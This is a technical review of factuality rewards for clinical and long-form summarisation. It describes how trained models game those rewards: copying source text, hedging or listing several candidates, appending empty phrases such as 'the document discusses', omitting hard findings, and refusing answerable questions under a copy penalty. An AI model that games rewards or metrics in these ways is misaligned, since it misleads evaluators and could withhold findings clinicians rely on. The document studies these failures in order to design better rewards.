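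The team checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 29 and 26 accurate, compared with 19 and 8 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The team told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but gave them no instructions about copying. The original model already copied some of the time and was accurate when it did, so the reward reinforced copying. Ziegler and colleagues also suspect that some labellers looked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy.

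Automatic checkers favour copying too. Models trained with the entailment reward of Roit and colleagues, for example, took slightly more of their summaries' words from the article. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much copying raises the reward and what happens when developers try to prevent it. Its models write long answers to questions from retrieved passages, not clinical summaries. The reward is source precision, counted by sentence with the passages as the source, so the mechanism should also apply to summaries, though the percentages may differ.

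### Why copying pays

Pham and colleagues count a word as copied if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also appears in the passages. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words are, and as authored otherwise. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n꜀ are copied and nₐ are authored, and the checker supports a share s꜀ of the copied ones and sₐ of the authored ones. The reward is

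R = (n꜀s꜀ + nₐsₐ) / n

If ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, n꜀/n, this becomes

R = ρs꜀ + (1 − ρ)sₐ = sₐ + ρ(s꜀ − sₐ)

The first term, sₐ, is the reliability of the model's own sentences, which training is supposed to improve. The second is a bonus for copying, and it is positive whenever the checker marks copied sentences as supported more often than the model's own.

Copying from the source usually raises the reward. On ASQA, a collection of factual questions that call for long answers, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that the open model Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and only 4.2% of those it copied. At these rates, the expected reward is 0.847 for an answer with no copied sentences, about 0.90 if half are copied, and 0.958 if all are. To reach 0.958 without copying, the model would have to eliminate nearly three quarters of its unsupported sentences. On ELI5, where the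 retrieved passages often contain little of the answer, the rejection rates were 23.9% and 3.0%, so the gain from copying was almost twice as large.

Copying would still earn a higher reward with a better checker, because copied sentences really are supported more often. Among 131,087 human-labeled sentences, 12.2% of the authored ones contained errors, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones.

### What the model learned

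The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in an answer about a song. The column gives the share of supported authored sentences that are vacuous. An answer counts as a refusal if every sentence declines to answer. Exact match measures how many of the correct short answers appear in the text.

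| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |
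| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum while exact match fell by 18 points. By the end, 81% of the answers contained no sentences the model had written itself. Copying alone can't account for a reward of 98.9, because copying everything at the original support rates would give only 95.8. The rest of the increase probably came from shorter answers, since a 14-word answer has little room for an unsupported claim.

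DPO also increased copying, even when the two answers in each training pair had copy shares within two percentage points of each other. Pham and colleagues conclude that preferring better-supported answers is enough to move a model's wording closer to that of the passages. A model can also raise this reward by writing empty sentences. Llama-3.1-8B did so under the same GRPO training, and its copying fell to 4.6%.

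### Penalising drift and copying

The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. The penalty doesn't distinguish between good and bad ways of raising the reward. In theory, the best model weights each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, as in Roit's experiment. Here the factor is exp(R/β), and Pham and colleagues used β = 0.04. An answer with all four sentences supported therefore gains a factor of exp(0.25/0.04), or about 518, over an equally probable answer with only three of four supported. The factor is the same whether the model wrote a better fourth sentence, copied one or left the weak one out, and a larger β would reduce all three incentives equally. Refusals may have increased because the starting model already refused 6.1% of the questions, so it could refuse more often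 without moving far from its original behavior.

The other defence subtracts a penalty for copying:

R − λ · (share of words copied)

The team set λ to the gap between s꜀ and sₐ on the training questions, which was 0.071 for this model, so that a copied sentence would earn no more than an authored one on average. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model declined to answer nearly two thirds of the questions. Refusals contain no copied text, and the checker must have counted most of them as supported, since the share of supported sentences still averaged 92.0%.

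In one printed example, the question is what tax rate applies to lottery winnings in California. According to the passage, California doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery, but a smaller Qwen model trained with either defence replied that the passages didn't contain the answer. Across all the models and question sets, a language-model judge found that the passages at least partly answered 47.2% of the questions that the copy-penalty models refused to answer. On the two Llama models, however, the copy penalty mainly shortened the answers, and refusals stayed below 13%.

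### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues propose a different reward, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which makes two changes to GRPO. The first is to score each sentence separately and give it credit only if it passes three tests:

- Fewer than half of its words are copied.
- The checker doesn't accept it from the question alone.
- The checker gives it a probability p above 0.5 of being supported by the passages.

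A sentence that passes all three earns

1 − ln p / ln 0.5

which is 0.58 for p = 0.75, 0.85 for p = 0.9 and 1 for p = 1. Any other sentence earns zero.

The second change is that ASC compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group. GRPO instead gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so a copied sentence benefits from the good sentences around it. Suppose two answers each have two well-supported authored sentences, and the first also has a copied sentence while the second has an unsupported one. Their ordinary rewards are 1 and 0.67, so GRPO gives everything in the first answer an advantage of +1 and everything in the second −1. This makes the copied sentence more probable and the second answer's two good sentences less probable. Under ASC, if the good sentences earn full credit, each of the four gets +0.71, while the copied and unsupported sentences each get −1.41.

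This flaw in GRPO also appears in samples from the untrained models, not just in contrived cases. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would raise the probability of 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the supported, non-vacuous authored ones, so the reward barely distinguishes the two.

The next table gives averages for Qwen3.5-9B over five question sets. The sentence reward is a simpler version of ASC that scores each sentence separately but checks only whether the passages support it.

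| Training | Authored sentences judged unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty had by far the lowest error rate, but only because the model wrote so little. ASC was the only method that reduced errors while adding content. Across four models and five question sets, the median error rate fell by 38% and the median number of supported authored sentences rose by 46%. Removing the copy test brought copying back up to 33.3%, above the untrained model's level.

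The size of the improvement is less certain. The judge behind these error rates was lenient, counting a sentence as unsupported only if the probability it gave to "Yes" was below about 3.5 in ten billion. When human annotators labelled sentences by Llama-3.1-8B on ELI5, they found that ASC reduced unsupported sentences from 33.2% to 24.8%, or by a quarter, while the judge's figures for ELI5 fell from 27.9% to 17.4%, or by 38%. Two language-model judges rated ASC's answers about equal overall to the untrained model's. Each competing method had only one training run per model.

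ASC answers most of the questions that the untrained model rightly refused because the passages lacked the answer. The judge usually preferred the refusals to ASC's answers. This drawback would matter in a hospital, because a summariser trained this way might be less willing to write that the record doesn't give a reason for stopping a drug.

### When the exact words are useful

It makes little sense to penalise a summary for copying a dose, a laboratory value or a carefully worded finding. In an example from *AgentEHR* (2026), which studies clinical decisions based on health records, a summary replaced a blood alcohol level of 83 mg/dL with a remark about possible recent drinking. Copying the number would have been safer. Copying a radiologist's "cannot exclude a small fracture" also preserves the uncertainty, which a paraphrase could easily lose.

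ASC's copy test would sometimes discourage copying a prescription exactly. If the record contains "furosemide 40 mg by mouth daily", the summary "Discharged on furosemide 40 mg by mouth daily" has eight words, six of them in an unbroken run from the record. The sentence therefore counts as copied and earns no reward, so the model would do better to reword the prescription. A shared run of four words, such as "furosemide 40 mg daily", would be too short to count. Pham and colleagues accept that plain faithfulness rewards are enough where readers want exact quotations.

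Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, argue for training models to copy more. They also found that models which copied more invented less. They filtered candidate answers for support, relevance and fluency, then used DPO to train models to prefer those with a high share of copied text. With 365 training examples, a version of Llama-3-8B reached 92.8% accuracy on a test where the passage contradicts common knowledge and the model has to follow the passage, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method. Their motivation is partly medical, since a clinician who knows little about a rare disease can't easily judge a paraphrase, whereas copied text shows directly what the source contains. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a system that returns only passages copied word for word.

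The two positions are easier to reconcile for question answering than for hospital summaries. Someone who asks a narrow question may need only the right sentence from the right document. A patient's record contains contradictory notes from different days, and a model trained to rely on the source still has to identify which note is current.

Copying a source exactly can mislead, even if the source is a published paper. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the specialists warned against repeating a source's mistakes, or doses studied in trials but not approved for clinical use.

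### Outdated notes and lost context

Clinicians copy from earlier notes too, so the record contains outdated text. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, examined notes by trainee doctors in one intensive care unit. A reviewer compared the copied text in 173 notes with orders, drug records and test results, and found 521 errors in 149 of the notes. According to one note, doctors were stopping dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, but they had since restarted it. Another included a statement that there was no new imaging, copied from a note two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past day.

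Outdated statements were more common in notes with more copied text, but the correlation was weak (0.22), and other kinds of error showed no such link. The reviewer didn't check text the doctors had typed themselves, so the study doesn't show that copied text is less accurate than typed text. Clinicians interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* admitted forgetting to update copied text, especially in hectic settings.

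For a source-grounded reward, all of these statements are evidence. Suppose a hospital record contains three notes:

- Day 1: "Acute kidney injury, likely from dehydration. Holding lisinopril."
- Day 3: "Kidney function back to baseline."
- Day 4: "Restarted lisinopril 10 mg daily."

A summary that copies the first note has two supported sentences and gets a reward of 1. Yet it presents a resolved problem as current and implies that the patient should stay off a blood-pressure drug that doctors have restarted. A better summary would be "The kidney injury resolved by day 3, and doctors restarted lisinopril on day 4." But the checker in Pham's experiments splits long sources into chunks and accepts a sentence only if a single chunk supports it. If the notes are in different chunks, the better summary could get a reward of 0.

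ASC wouldn't solve this problem. It would give the copied sentences no credit, but the accurate sentence would still fail the support test. Checking each half of that sentence as a separate claim would help it pass, but an ordinary faithfulness reward would still give full credit to the copied note.

Current language models may not reliably catch such timing errors either. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which builds timelines from mental health records, compared a language-model judge with human reviewers on 52 notes. The reviewers found 175 cases where the timeline gave an admission date to a medication or personal detail from before the stay, and the judge missed 169 of them.

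A copied sentence can also become false when it loses its context. "Breast cancer at 45" is true in the family history section but wrong in a list of the patient's own conditions. "Much improved since yesterday" loses its meaning in a summary written a week later. A checker that looks for matching text will accept both, because their context is in a separate heading or date stamp.

### When a gold summary discourages copying

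A reference-grounded reward discourages copying when the copied sentences include facts that the expert left out. Suppose a gold summary contains 8 claims, and a model copies four long sentences from the record that contain those 8 claims and 12 others. The copied summary has a source precision of 1, but its reference F1 is 2 × 8 / (20 + 8), or 0.57. A rewritten summary with only the 8 claims scores 1 on both. The reward penalizes only the extra facts, so a model that copied just the right phrases would avoid the penalty.

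Hospital summaries offer some protection of this kind. Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues (2021) studied about 109,000 stays at a New York hospital in *What's in a Summary?*. On average, 83% of the words in the doctors' summaries matched text in the notes, but 64% of the matching fragments were single words and another 25% were pairs, which suggests a good deal of rewriting. The longest copied passages were usually in the opening line, which gives the patient's age, history and reason for admission.

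They also measured how well copying alone could score, using a program that saw the gold summary and picked the source sentences that added most to the word overlap. It reached an F1 of 0.50 for single words and 0.30 for word pairs, while a trained extractor that couldn't see the gold summary at test time reached 0.27 and 0.11. One sentence provided about half of the program's score. Rewarding overlap with these summaries would therefore encourage a model to copy one or two well-chosen sentences, but would offer much less for copying more. An accurate summary in different words might also score low, so these figures don't isolate a penalty for copying.

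Comparing with gold summaries does almost nothing to discourage copying in news summarization. In Ziegler's experiments, the first three sentences of a news article averaged 31.6 on three ROUGE scores against the gold summaries, slightly more than the 31.1 of a model trained to imitate those summaries. Starting from that model before applying the human-preference reward reduced copying of whole sentences from 98% to 30%, but only 20 of the 30 summaries checked were accurate, compared with 29 for the model that copied.

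Checking against a gold summary doesn't catch an outdated sentence if the gold summary's author copied it too. If the doctor pasted "Holding lisinopril" from the first day's note into the discharge summary, the statement appears in both the source and the gold summary, and either reward gives full credit to a model that repeats it. Shing's adjusted F₃, which requires a fact to appear in both texts, would also count it as correct.

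## Hedged and empty sentences

A model that doesn't copy can still raise a source-grounded reward by making weaker claims. If a pneumothorax is present, then one is possible, so a strict entailment checker will accept the weaker statement. It should reject the reverse, because a possible pneumothorax may not exist. An entailment reward should therefore catch a summary that is more certain than the source, but not one that is less certain.

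### Three wordings under four rewards

The table gives a score for every combination of three wordings, from 0 for no credit to 1 for full credit. The scores apply when the gold summary keeps the source's wording. The question is "Is there a pneumothorax?", and the answers from the two texts (yes, possibly or no) must match exactly. The last two columns reduce each text to present or absent before comparing them, and differ in how they count "possible".

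| Source and gold summary | Generated summary | Entailment | Question answering | Gold summary, possible = present | Gold summary, possible = absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Present | Possible | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Present | Absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible | Present | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Possible | Possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Possible | Absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
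| Absent | Present | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absent | Possible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Absent | Absent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A comparison with the gold summary that distinguishes all three wordings would give the same scores as the question, unless the gold summary omits the source's hedge.

The model has an incentive to hedge when it is unsure, because it may misread a long record and can't see the gold summary. Suppose it gives a 70% chance that the text it will be checked against reads "present", 20% that it reads "possible" and 10% that it reads "absent". With an entailment check, writing "possible" earns 0.9 on average and writing "present" earns 0.7. With a question-based check, "possible" earns 0.2 and "present" earns 0.7. If that check counts "possible" as present, both earn 0.9. If it counts "possible" as absent, "possible" earns 0.3 and "present" still earns 0.7. Only entailment favors the hedge,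 and it does so whatever the probabilities are, since every source that supports "present" also supports "possible".

Hedging can go so far that a sentence becomes empty. "A pneumothorax may or may not be present" is true of every patient, so a strict entailment checker would accept it with any source.

Real checkers don't always follow this logic. Readers usually take "possible" to mean "not confirmed", so a checker trained on human judgments may have learned to reject "possible pneumothorax" when the source states a definite pneumothorax. A developer would have to test each checker on pairs like this.

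Question answering is also less strict in practice than in the table. If the question is "What is in the right chest?", "There is a pneumothorax" and "There may be a pneumothorax" can both yield the answer "a pneumothorax", which earns full credit. If the answer includes the hedge, "possible pneumothorax" has a word-overlap F1 of 0.67 with "pneumothorax", the same score as "no pneumothorax".

### What the CheXpert labels do with "possible"

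The labeller behind the 2019 radiology reward can recognise hedges. It marks each observation as positive (1), negative (0), uncertain (u) or blank if the report doesn't mention it (*CheXpert*, 2019). A reward that compares only present and absent has to convert the uncertain labels. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) describes the two simplest conversions: U-Ones, which treats them as positive, and U-Zeros, which treats them as negative.

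How a labeller treats hedged mentions can change its score considerably. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) used the labeller to predict from each report what the X-ray showed. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), the same labeller on the same reports had an F1 of 0.30 when hedged mentions counted as negative (U-Zeros) and 0.51 when they counted as positive (U-Ones). Many of the hedged mentions evidently referred to real atelectasis, which U-Zeros missed.

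Zhang and colleagues count uncertain findings as present, which amounts to U-Ones. They did this for simplicity and say the score could be modified to account for uncertainty. In one of their printed examples, the radiologist's impression reports edema, effusions and opacities "which may represent infection versus atelectasis". The baseline's stock phrase, "no significant interval change", scored 0.33, so it was wrong on six of the nine labels. Those six would be the three definite findings, the label for a normal X-ray and the two hedged diagnoses, if those counted as present. In that case, a summary that reported the same findings but diagnosed both infection and atelectasis outright would have had a perfect fact score.

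The Rhode Island summary that wrongly kept an old opacity fits less well. Its score of 0.75 means that only two of eight labels differed, but four would be expected to differ: the opacity, the two hedged diagnoses (atelectasis and pneumonia) and the normal label. The labeller may have missed some of them.

U-Ones treats a hedged finding as a positive one, so a model that adds "may represent pneumonia" when the radiologist didn't mention pneumonia loses as much reward as if it had diagnosed pneumonia. Zhang and colleagues' examples are consistent with this. In two of the four reports they print, the baseline added a list of possible diagnoses that was not in the radiologist's impression, and the model trained on both rewards did not. In the other two, the radiologist hedged and the trained model used the same hedge. These are selected examples, and the word-overlap reward could also explain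 them. U-Ones doesn't reward keeping a hedge, so only the word-overlap reward and the next-word training favoured "may represent" over "represents".

The RadGraph reward of Delbrouck and colleagues keeps "uncertain" as a separate status, so "possible pneumothorax" doesn't match "pneumothorax", and a model loses as much reward for making a claim firmer as for weakening it. The published radiology rewards therefore differ in how they treat hedging, and two models trained on the same reports with different rewards could learn to hedge differently.

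Any such policy also depends on recognising the hedge. *CheXbert* (2020), which trained a language model to replace the labeller's rules, lists reports in which the rules marked an uncertain finding as positive. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) explains that rule-based labellers detect explicit markers such as "possibly" and "cannot be ruled out", but often miss uncertainty about causes or in a doctor's opinion. A model could keep or drop those subtler hedges without changing its reward.

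### Naming every candidate

Another way to hedge is to name several candidates. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* rewards answers to clinical questions partly by the F1 between the medical concepts in the answer and those in the reference. Tanna and Jindal, who designed the reward, suggest that it is harder to game by hedging than a learned reward model, because the answer must name the right concept. They left testing this to future work.

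The formula gives some reason for doubt. Suppose the reference contains one concept, heparin. An answer that names only heparin scores 1, and one that names only another drug scores 0. An answer that says "heparin, warfarin or apixaban" scores 2 × 1 / (3 + 1), or 0.5. If the correct drug is certainly one of these three and the model's best guess has a 40% chance of being right, giving only that guess scores 0.4 on average, while listing all three scores 0.5. Listing all three scores higher on average whenever the best guess has less than a 50% chance of being right. Words such as "possibly" add no concept, so they don't lower the score.

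The concept score makes up only 30% of the total reward. A language-model judge contributes 60%, and it is supposed to catch what the concepts miss. The judge gives a probability to each mark from 0 to 5, and the program converts these into

1 − H / log₂ 6

where H is the entropy of the six probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Tanna and Jindal describe this as rewarding distributions concentrated on high marks. As printed, however, the formula depends only on the concentration. A judge that is certain an empty answer deserves 0 gives it the same reward as an answer that certainly deserves 5.

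### Six metrics and a phrase with no content

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether sentences with no facts in them can raise a factuality score. They used six source-based metrics, including several that other researchers have used to train or select summarisers. To find a suitable phrase, they looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the top-scoring fifth of summaries under each metric. This led to the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a phrase that asserts the summary's accuracy, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses."

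They scored each phrase first in place of the summary and then appended to it. For comparison, they measured how the metrics' scores changed when people corrected a summary's errors with as few edits as possible.

| Metric | Method | After human corrections | Empty phrase alone | Empty phrase appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | Question answering | No change on average | Little effect | Little effect |
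| SummaC-Conv | Entailment | Little or no rise | Up by more than 0.2 | Up by about 0.1 to 0.15 |
| UniEval | Model trained to evaluate text | Small rise | Up by more than 0.2 | Up by about 0.1 to 0.15 |
| AlignScore | Model trained to compare texts | Among the largest rises | Up by more than 0.2 | Up by about 0.1 to 0.15 |
| MiniCheck | Model trained to check facts | Among the largest rises | Up by more than 0.2 | Up by about 0.1 to 0.15 |
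| ChatGPT-DA | GPT-4 with a scoring prompt | Among the largest rises | Down | Down |

For the four metrics in the middle, appending an empty phrase raised scores about as much as correcting the errors did. On 115 summaries whose generating model was known, adding the phrases raised scores three to eight times as much as switching from small models to larger ones such as GPT-4, especially on the entailment metric and the trained models.

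The printed examples suggest that adding an empty sentence raises the average score, even though the false statement remains. MiniCheck gave 0.005 to an unsupported sentence about water having a "structural memory", 0.98 to "The document discusses", and 0.49 to the two together, which is their average. An example for UniEval shows the same pattern, with 0.48 and 0.99 separately and 0.74 together. If a checker supports s of a summary's n sentences, adding k empty sentences that it also accepts raises source precision from s/n to (s + k)/(n + k). With three of four sentences supported, adding two empty ones would raise it from 0.75 to 0.83.

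In the SummaC and AlignScore examples, the combined score is well above the average, so dilution can't fully explain the increase. In the AlignScore example, adding the phrase, which scored 0.93 on its own, raised the score from 0.33 to 0.76. The phrase may also have made the original sentence look better supported.

Not every filler sentence raises scores. A general remark about complex topics requiring "a multifaceted approach" lowered them on all six metrics. Appending the hedge "This summary reflects one possible understanding, though interpretations may differ" raised MiniCheck and UniEval scores about as much as the other phrases did, but lowered SummaC and AlignScore scores.

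QuestEval's stability is less reassuring because its scores didn't respond to corrections either. A reward that doesn't rise when an error is removed can't train a model to remove it. Yet in Tang, Cohan and Gerstein's experiment on clinical studies, training with QuestEval raised human ratings on both tasks. Ramprasad and Wallace's corrections were minimal edits, and a metric may miss those while still distinguishing summaries that differ more.

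GPT-4 was the most robust judge. Its scores fell when the phrases were added, and when asked to explain, it sometimes identified the phrase as misleading. But its score rose when the hedge about interpretations replaced the whole summary, so a text with no information about the source could score higher than a flawed summary. Ramprasad and Wallace also warn that GPT may judge a summary by information from its training instead of by the document. In a hospital, such a judge might accept the usual dose of a drug when the record gives an unusual one.

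Rewording a sentence to use a negation, without changing its meaning, lowered the scores on every metric. One rewording replaced "mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" with a statement that the author "did not realize" the test wasn't on that day. This matters for clinical text, where many important statements are negative. GPT-4 wrote these rewordings and may have introduced some real errors, although Ramprasad and Wallace think this was rare.

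### From a weak metric to a learned habit

All of these are tests of metrics. Ramprasad and Wallace chose the phrases and added them to finished summaries, and no model learned to produce them. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce text that the model writes during training, and a clinical summariser is unlikely to write "the document discusses" by chance, particularly with a KL penalty.

Hedges are much easier for training to find. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) notes that phrases such as "possible", "likely" and "cannot exclude" are common in radiology reports. A model trained on such reports already assigns these phrases a fair probability, so its samples will often include both a firm and a hedged version of the same finding. If the checker scores the hedged version higher, training can make it more frequent without changing the model much.

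Some training evidence comes from outside medicine. In Pham and colleagues' experiments on long answers, defences against copying led to more empty sentences and more refusals. Roit and colleagues found that news summaries became broader under an entailment reward, though a broader statement isn't the same as a less certain one.

No published experiment seems to have counted hedges in clinical summaries before and after training on a factuality reward, so the claim that models will learn to hedge clinical findings has been argued but not shown. A fairly simple experiment could test it by labeling each finding as present, possible or absent in the source and in the summaries from before and after training, then counting how often the certainty changed in each direction. If findings that are "present" in the source became "possible" in the summaries more often after training, that would be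 a sign that the model was gaming the reward.

### Keeping the hedges that belong

Penalising every hedge would remove the incentive to hedge, but it would also remove information that doctors act on. A doctor may repeat the scan for a possible pneumothorax, treat a definite one, and look for another cause of the symptoms if pneumothorax has been ruled out. If a finding is "possible" in the source, a model that can't hedge has to write "present" or "absent", neither of which the source entails, or leave the finding out. An entailment reward combined with such a penalty would favour leaving it out.

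A better rule would compare the certainty of each claim with that of the source and penalise changes in both directions. Requiring the claim and the source to entail each other would do this, since "possible" doesn't entail "present". But it would also penalise summaries for leaving out details, which they may reasonably do. For example, "pneumothorax" doesn't entail "small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung". The program would have to score certainty separately from detail.

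Three levels (positive, negative and uncertain) may also be too few. "Likely pneumonia" and "pneumonia cannot be excluded" are both uncertain, but the first is a much better reason to start antibiotics. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating radiology reports, asks radiologists to choose among five levels instead. It also notes that more conservative radiologists may choose "uncertain" even when the evidence suggests that a condition is likely present. A hedge in a gold summary therefore reflects its author's caution as well as the patient's condition, while the source at least records how certain its own author was.

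Empty sentences need a different test because they may contain no finding whose certainty could be compared. Gabriel and colleagues expect a sound metric to give a blank summary a score near 0. Source precision is undefined for a blank summary because it divides zero by zero, and a program that sets the value to 1 would reward writing nothing. Setting it to 0 handles blank summaries but not empty phrases such as "the document discusses". One option is to check each sentence against another patient's record too, and give no credit if both records support it. This would deny credit to "A pneumothorax may or may not be present", but also to "no pneumothorax" whenever the other patient didn't have one either. The comparison would need many records, and even then it could deny credit for a normal result that the doctor needs to know.

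## Omission of critical findings

Under a source-grounded reward, a model can avoid a penalty just as well by omitting a finding as by hedging it. A reader can question a hedged finding because it is still in the summary in a weaker form, but has no sentence to question when the finding is left out. In the experiments of Roit and Tang and their colleagues, trained models dropped times, places and a drug's route of administration. A model has the same incentive to omit an allergy or a possible tumour.

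### When a true finding lowers the score

Suppose the checker supports k of a summary's n claims, so that source precision is k/n. If the model adds a claim that the checker accepts with probability p, expected precision becomes (k + p)/(n + 1). This is an improvement only if

n(k + p) > k(n + 1), which simplifies to p > k/n

Adding a claim raises expected precision only if the claim is more likely to pass than the average claim already in the summary. Suppose 19 of 20 claims pass, so precision is 0.95. A true finding of a slow decline in kidney function might pass only 80% of the time, because the checker must compare results from several notes to confirm it. Adding this finding lowers expected precision to 0.943, so the model gets a higher expected reward by omitting it.

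Deleting the claims least likely to pass also raises a summary's expected precision. If a summary has four claims that would pass with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, its expected precision is 0.91. Removing the weakest claim raises this to 0.95, removing the next weakest raises it to 0.97, and keeping only the safest claim raises it to 0.99.

This calculation does not account for the importance of the finding. A patient's age almost always passes because it is in every note, but a diagnosis that depends on combining three notes may not pass.

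Including recall lowers the threshold for adding a claim. Suppose 30 facts belong in the summary, and 19 of the summary's 20 claims each match a different one. F1 is then 2 × 19 / (20 + 30), or 0.76. As with guesses about a gold summary, adding a claim raises expected F1 if its chance of a match exceeds half the current F1, here 0.38. The complex finding is well above that threshold, and adding it raises expected F1 to 0.78. The F₃ of Shing and colleagues is 10 × 19 / (20 + 9 × 30), or 0.66, and its threshold is a tenth of the current score, about 0.07.

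| Reward | Current score | A new claim pays if its chance of passing exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| F₃ | 0.66 | 0.07 |

The low thresholds also encourage guessing. F₃ does this more than F₁, because under F₃ the model gains from including a claim with only a 10% chance of being right. A reward strong enough to make the model include every doubtful finding will also make it include invented ones.

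### One fact in thirty

These thresholds assume that the summary has room for another claim. If it doesn't, including one fact means leaving out another, and unweighted recall gives every fact equal credit. A critical finding among 30 wanted facts adds only one thirtieth to the recall score.

Suppose the model has room for either a lung nodule, which the checker would match 80% of the time, or the patient's occupation, which it would match 99% of the time. With 30 reference facts, the nodule adds 0.027 (0.8/30) to expected recall and the occupation adds 0.033 (0.99/30). The occupation also adds more to expected precision. A model trained on F1 would therefore leave out the nodule, even though F1 penalises omissions.

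### How often AI-written notes leave things out

Most published audits of AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded conversations, found more omissions than any other kind of error. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors, though the lowest and highest figures come from quite different tests.

In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (2024), Kernberg, Gold and Mohan had ChatGPT-4 write three notes for each of 14 simulated visits, using a one-sentence prompt. They compared the notes with lists of the elements that two clinical experts expected. On average, 86.3% of the errors were omissions, 10.5% were additions and 3.2% were incorrect facts. One omission, in a pneumonia case, was the recommendation to admit the patient to hospital.

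The three notes for a visit often differed. On average, 53% of the expected elements were correct in all three notes, and nearly 30% were correct in only one or two. This variation is inconvenient for a doctor but could help training. The model was already writing some notes that contained facts missing from others, so a reward that detected the difference could reinforce the more complete notes.

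*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial products. Medical residents acted out scripts based on 11 real consultations, then checked the 44 draft notes the products produced. They found 127 errors in 31 of the notes. Omissions accounted for 55 of one product's 66 errors (83%) and 33 of the other's 61 (54%), or 69% of all errors. The paper adds that noticing an omission depends on the doctor's memory of the conversation.

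The third audit, *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025), tested five products on 14 simulated visits. It graded the notes against lists of key elements and rated the potential harm of the errors.

Omissions don't make up most of the errors in every task. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, and only 10 of those errors were omissions. A medication history has a fixed set of fields, such as name, strength and directions, which probably makes omissions easier to avoid than in a free-text note.

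The omission rate also depends on what reviewers think belongs in a note. In a companion study of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes and a verified omission in 15% (87 notes). The largest group of failures was missing or wrong allergy and medication information. Their checking panel upheld 32.2% of suspected wrong doses but only 6.1% of suspected omissions.

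### Notes with one fact removed

Testing automatic detection of omissions requires notes known to lack a particular fact. To make such notes for their study of language-model judges, Fox and colleagues started with clean notes, including the ones they had rebuilt from transcripts after finding errors in clinicians' own notes. They then made 500 pairs of a clean note and a copy with one planted error. The error is a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in 202. Two models graded each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral under a written rubric, and the lower grade counted when they disagreed.

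Facts were hard to remove completely because about a third of them appeared in more than one place in the clinical notes. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed a check by other models, so the team also included partial removals. The main test used 293 of the omission pairs. The fact was completely gone in 150, a fragment remained in 86, and a full restatement remained elsewhere in the note in 57.

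The team tested eight versions of a judge, all running on the same GPT model. They varied three things:

- whether the judge checked only faithfulness to the transcript or completeness as well
- whether it answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10
- whether the program asked it once or eight times and combined the answers.

Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below the matching clean note, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

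The version that did best on omissions checked completeness, gave a score and answered eight times. It reached 0.69 when the fact was completely gone, 0.61 when a fragment remained and 0.53 when a restatement remained. On critical facts it reached 0.68, not much better than its overall result of 0.63. Two of the designs run on a Gemini model also did much worse on omissions (0.55 and 0.68) than on added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96).

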